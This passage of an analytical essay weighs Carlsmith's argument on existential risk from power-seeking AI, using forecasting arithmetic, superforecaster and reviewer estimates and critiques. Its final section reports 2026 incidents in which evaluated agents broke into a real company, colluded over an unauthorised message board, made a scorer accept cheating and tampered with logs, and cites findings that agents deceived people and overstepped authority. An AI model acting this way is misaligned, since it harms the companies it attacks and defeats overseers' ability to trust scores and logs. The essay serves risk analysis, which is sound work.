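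The same essay gives a rule for readers who expect to grow more worried as AI improves. Nobody should give more than a 50% chance that one of their own probabilities will later double, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than their present one. A small rise can still be likely. In an example the essay credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill them. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell them so. Their chance of dying is 8% now, but it will probably rise to 10% after the first mile, because there is an 80% chance that they will see no sign.

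On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, confirmation that APS systems had arrived should have raised his risk estimate from 5% to about 8%. Rising autonomy scores could not raise it further just by making arrival more likely. Someone who accepted those numbers and then jumped to 50% would have to be reacting to something else about the systems, or admitting that the original numbers were too low.

### More confident about capability, less worried about catastrophe

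Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by superforecasters, asked 21 of them to review the report in September 2022. They worked alone at first. Good Judgment then let them discuss the questions as a team, added other superforecasters and collected final answers in May 2023. The "middle half" leaves out roughly the highest and lowest quarters of the numerical answers, and the ratio is its upper end divided by its lower end.

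| Premise | Median, Sept 2022 | Middle half, Sept 2022 | Ratio | Median, May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APS systems possible | 67.5% | 35–90% | 2.6 | 80% |
| Incentives | 85% | 70–95% | 1.4 | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder | 50% | 39–70% | 1.8 | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 5–50% | 10 | 25% |
| Loss of human power | 13.5% | 1–29% | 29 | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 20–98% | 4.9 | 40% |

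In May 2023 the group was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but put the overall risk at 1%. The product of its first three probabilities is double his, but the product of its last three is about a fiftieth of his. The gap in the last three is partly due to ethical judgments, because a forecaster can expect AI systems to take over without thinking that this would make the future much worse.

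The pattern may also come from the breadth of Carlsmith's definition, since counting more modest systems makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the later ones harder. Two forecasters with the same view of the future could give quite different answers to both premises, depending on which systems they count.

The same project shows how much definitions matter. In May 2023 the superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of arriving by 2070, but gave AGI only 40%. These answers are compatible because AGI is the more demanding milestone. The 40-point gap is more than three times the 12.5-point rise in the median for APS systems since the previous September, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of that rise may have nothing to do with the new models, because the group had changed and its members had talked to one another.

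The product of the six medians fell from 0.9% in September to 0.2% in May, but the median answer for the overall risk rose from 0.3% to 1%. As with the LEAP panel's answers, multiplying medians can mislead, so the table shows which premises divide the superforecasters but not what they believe overall.

### Agreement on arrival, disagreement on risk

The overall risk is the product of the premises' probabilities, so ratios between forecasts matter more than differences in percentage points. Moving from the superforecasters' 25th to 75th percentile forecast multiplies the overall risk by 2.6 for the capability premise, by 10 for the damage premise and by 29 for the loss of human power. In percentage points, the superforecasters disagreed about capability as much as about most of the later premises.

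Twelve other reviewers, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, disagreed even more. Their answers for the capability premise ran from 10% to above 99%, roughly a tenfold range. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to above 77%, a ratio of nearly four million to one. Tiny probabilities exaggerate such ratios, but the overall estimates still vary far more after we remove the three highest and three lowest answers to each question. The remaining overall estimates differ by a factor of 24, compared with 1.4 for the capability premise.

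Some individual answers show this more clearly than the ranges do. The philosophers David Thorstad and Ben Levinstein both gave the capability premise 75%, but their overall risk estimates were 0.00002% and 12%, respectively. An anonymous reviewer was more than 99% sure that APS systems would be possible but put the overall risk below 0.001%. David Wallace, also a philosopher, gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being possible by 2070 and put the overall risk at 2%, which implies a 20% risk if the systems become possible. That is more than twice the conditional risk in Carlsmith's original numbers.

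Better evidence about capability would therefore settle little of this disagreement. It would raise Wallace's overall estimate from 2% towards 20%, but it couldn't change the anonymous reviewer's.

### How an earlier date changes the later premises

So far, these calculations have changed only the probability of the capability premise. But the later premises assume that APS systems have become possible, and they have the same 2070 deadline, so an earlier arrival can make them more probable even if nobody learns anything new about the systems' motives.

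Earlier arrival allows more time for something to go wrong. If APS systems become possible in 2035, they have about 35 years to cause a catastrophe that counts towards the premise, compared with about ten if they become possible in 2060. The lognormal example from earlier shows how quickly this exposure grows. The figures below assume that the systems will arrive eventually, use a log-standard deviation of 1, and count arrival after 2070 as zero years of exposure.

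| Median wait from end of 2026 | Share arriving by end of 2070 | Average years of exposure by end of 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 years | 54% | 11.6 |
| 20 years | 78% | 20.8 |
| 10 years | 93% | 29.7 |
| 5 years | 98.5% | 36.1 |

Cutting the median wait from 10 years to 5 makes arrival by 2070 only about 6% more likely in relative terms, but it increases average exposure by 22%. If every year with APS systems carried the same small risk, the overall risk would rise almost as fast as the exposure. Better test scores could then keep raising the risk before 2070 long after they stopped having much effect on the probability of the capability premise.

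Some of this increase depends only on where the deadline falls. If a catastrophe that would have happened in 2080 happens in 2055 instead, the risk before 2070 goes up, but the chance that it ever happens stays the same. Longer exposure also adds less risk if people get better at controlling the systems. With a constant risk of 0.5% a year, ten years of exposure gives a total risk of 4.9% and 35 years gives 16%. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and halves every five years, the totals are 5.3% and 6.9%.

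Earlier arrival also leaves less time to prepare, which should raise the probabilities of misalignment, large-scale damage and loss of control. When Carlsmith gave the difficulty premise 40%, he noted that "50 years is a long time to make progress". If the systems arrive in 2031, researchers will have had ten of those years.

The systems would also be more like the ones researchers study today, which could raise or lower the risk. Safety methods tested on current models would be more likely to work on APS systems. But developers would also be more likely to build APS systems with current training methods, and Carlsmith expected alignment to be especially difficult when training selects systems for their measured behaviour without giving developers direct control or understanding of the systems' objectives. Wallace was more hopeful, partly because he suspected that nobody could build APS systems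 without understanding AI goals fairly well. Developers have achieved rising scores without that understanding, so the scores weaken his reason for hope to the extent that they are evidence that current methods are enough to build APS systems.

A last invented example shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose the risk from APS systems is 12% if they arrive before 2045 and 4% if they arrive between 2045 and 2070. Someone who sees a 65% chance of arrival by 2070, split evenly between the two periods, would estimate the risk at 8% conditional on arrival and 5.2% overall. Good test results then raise the chance of arrival to 85%, with four-fifths of it before 2045. The conditional risk rises to 10.4% and the overall risk to 8.8%. If the conditional risk had stayed at 8%, the overall risk would have risen only to 6.8%. More than half of the increase therefore comes from the later premises,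 although the test results contained no information about motives.

Nobody knows how much the risk differs between early and late arrival. Early arrival leaves less time to prepare and lengthens exposure, both of which raise the risk. An earlier date therefore probably makes the argument's later premises more likely to be true, unless safety research on current models transfers very well to powerful agents.

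### Objections to multiplying premises

Carlsmith did not put much trust in the figure he got by multiplying the probabilities of his premises. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high estimates for each premise, and his central figure moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also warned that long chains of premises can bias the result. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so each additional premise lowers the total. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when estimating later ones. And the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

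Estimating each premise without assuming the earlier ones are true can greatly change the final probability. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Three things must go wrong for a catastrophe, and each has a 90% chance in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Taken separately, each has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. But if one thing has gone wrong, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 82%, and if that also goes wrong, the chance of the third rises to 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct probability of about 36.5%.

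Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called 5% "much too low". He preferred a shorter chain of premises, assigning 85% to APS systems becoming possible, 95% to aligning them being very hard, and 95% to misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives 77%, which he regarded as a minimum. He expected society to respond so badly that even a moderately difficult alignment problem could be fatal. He thought an argument for survival should have the longer list of premises, because survival requires many things to go right.

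Eli Lifland gave the capability premise 65%, as Carlsmith did, but put the overall risk at 30%. He argued that asking how a catastrophe might happen makes people think about one system or one developer, when they should ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system. If ten developers each independently had a 20% chance of deploying one, there would be an 89% chance that at least one did. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters, but he objected to Lifland's wider proposal to estimate the chance of a good future, because that estimate would also depend on human misuse of AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

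*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a 2021 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a similar argument. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that the catastrophe *won't* happen, and asked what evidence could have raised the estimate if the existing evidence hadn't. Another participant answered that the two outcomes aren't symmetrical, since most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen and it takes a special argument to show that this one is likely. A third noted that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

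Carlsmith replied that merging premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he conceded that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, provides a better check because he filled in his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported 3% in the *Alignment Newsletter*, then corrected it to about 4%. Soares and Lifland probably disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how the world would deal with dangerous systems, and only partly about arithmetic.

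The superforecasters' answers provide some evidence of bias, though not much. About a dozen of the 21 gave an overall estimate of the risk that matches the product of their six answers, so they probably multiplied those answers to get it. When the overall estimate differed widely from the product, it was usually higher. One forecaster gave an overall estimate of 15%, although their answers multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5%, with a product of 0.007%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the twelve other reviewers, gave an overall estimate of 65% and answers that multiply to 44%. The overall estimates may be higher because multiplying produces numbers that are too low, or because people were also thinking of catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

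These objections affect how much test scores matter. On Soares's numbers, raising the capability premise from 85% to 100% adds more than 13 percentage points to the overall risk. On Carlsmith's, raising it from 65% to 100% adds less than three points, and on the superforecasters', raising it from 80% to 100% adds about a quarter of a point. So a critic who persuades someone that the later premises are likely also gives them more reason to care about the capability premise.

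### Would capable systems seek that much power?

Thorstad disputes the motivational premises. The usual argument for them is that power helps with almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek it. He thinks it is too quick to infer from this that an agent would do whatever is useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even an agent that does pursue power may not want anything like permanent control over humanity.

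He examines several mathematical theorems meant to show that AI systems will seek power, and finds that they prove less than the argument needs. Some show only that an agent would keep its options open or avoid being shut down. A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows that any desirable reward function has many undesirable variants, but it assumes almost nothing about the people who choose the reward, and developers don't choose at random. In an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a superintelligent agent divides resources among regions of the universe and is willing to strip the resources from any region it doesn't care about. The model doesn't establish whether a real system would be indifferent to the region where people live.

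Thorstad also objects that in such models, AI systems are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Current AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. If he is right, progress in capability is partly good news, because a system that understands power well enough to count as an APS system will probably understand ethics too.

But understanding ethics doesn't guarantee caring about it. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program designed to lose. Greater intelligence would not make it try to win or to fight poverty, even once it knew what people mean by "good". Thorstad accepts that a system could lack moral motivation, but he wants an argument that this lack would be severe enough to lead to humanity's disempowerment.

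Carlsmith's argument can also hold without the theorems. He deliberately avoided relying on models of agents that maximise a utility function, and his fifth premise concerns the combined effect of many systems' power-seeking. Even if no single system wants to rule the world, humanity could lose power if many of them each take a little more control than anyone intended and people can't take it back. So Thorstad's requirement of a motive for global domination is somewhat stronger than the argument needs. His criticism is a good reason not to treat power-seeking as proven, but the failure of a proof doesn't by itself justify the 0.1% probability he gave the difficulty premise when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. A probability that low also requires positive reasons to expect that developers will find alignment easy.

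### What the incidents of 2026 reveal about motives

Until recently, this debate rested mostly on theory and staged tests, which models may recognise as tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also being evaluated, but they broke into a real company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises what he and two METR researchers found. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents had a way of cheating that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days working together to make the scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

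The incident is clearly evidence of capability, since the agents planned, divided up work and kept working for days. It is also evidence about motives, because an equally able system that respected its limits wouldn't have tried this, and a less able one with the same tendencies might have tried something similar and failed. But the agents appear to have been aiming for a better score, and there is much weaker evidence that they were aiming for lasting power.

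This agrees with an earlier, broader finding in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

Carlsmith's concern is that systems will acquire power because it helps with whatever else they are trying to do, even if they don't value it for its own sake. Breaking into another company to get a better test score is a small-scale example. But an agent whose goal ends with the test gains little from influence that would outlast it. It would have more reason to keep any access it gained, and to stop people from taking it back, if its goal took years to achieve.

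To see how far the incident should change someone's mind, suppose they consider three possibilities about current agents, with the starting probabilities below. They think an incident like July's had a 5% chance of happening if the agents respect their limits, 50% if they break limits only to finish tasks, and 60% if they would also seek lasting power given a good opportunity. They then take into account that nobody has caught an agent making a serious bid for lasting power in real use. They think it was certain that nobody would have caught one under the first two possibilities, and 60% likely under the third, since such an agent might have had no good opportunity yet or might be waiting for one.

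| What current agents are like | Before | After the incident | After no known bid for lasting power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respect their limits | 50% | 9% | 10% |
| Break limits to finish tasks | 40% | 70% | 77% |
| Would also seek lasting power | 10% | 21% | 14% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the incident can be alarming without being strong evidence of a drive for lasting power. The incident is strong evidence against the idea that the agents respect their limits, but it barely helps us tell which of the other two possibilities is true.

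LessWrong's page on the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, describes an agent that decided not to take part because it judged another agent's actions to be malicious. This gives some support to Thorstad's view that capable systems can recognise wrongdoing and act on it. But many other agents went ahead, and in a world with many agents the worst-behaved ones may matter most.

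The investigation supports only limited conclusions. beSpacific (2026) relays that the three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a single week of activity. They studied one company's agents in an evaluation that rewarded breaking into computer systems, so the same agents might behave better in ordinary office work.

The incidents also bear on the later premises, whatever the agents' motives. Carlsmith gave large-scale damage a 65% chance. Much of the other 35% came from his expectation that smaller failures would happen first and that people would respond to them. Soares doubted that people would respond well enough. The July attack was one of these smaller failures, and OpenAI's response to it didn't prevent another incident in September.
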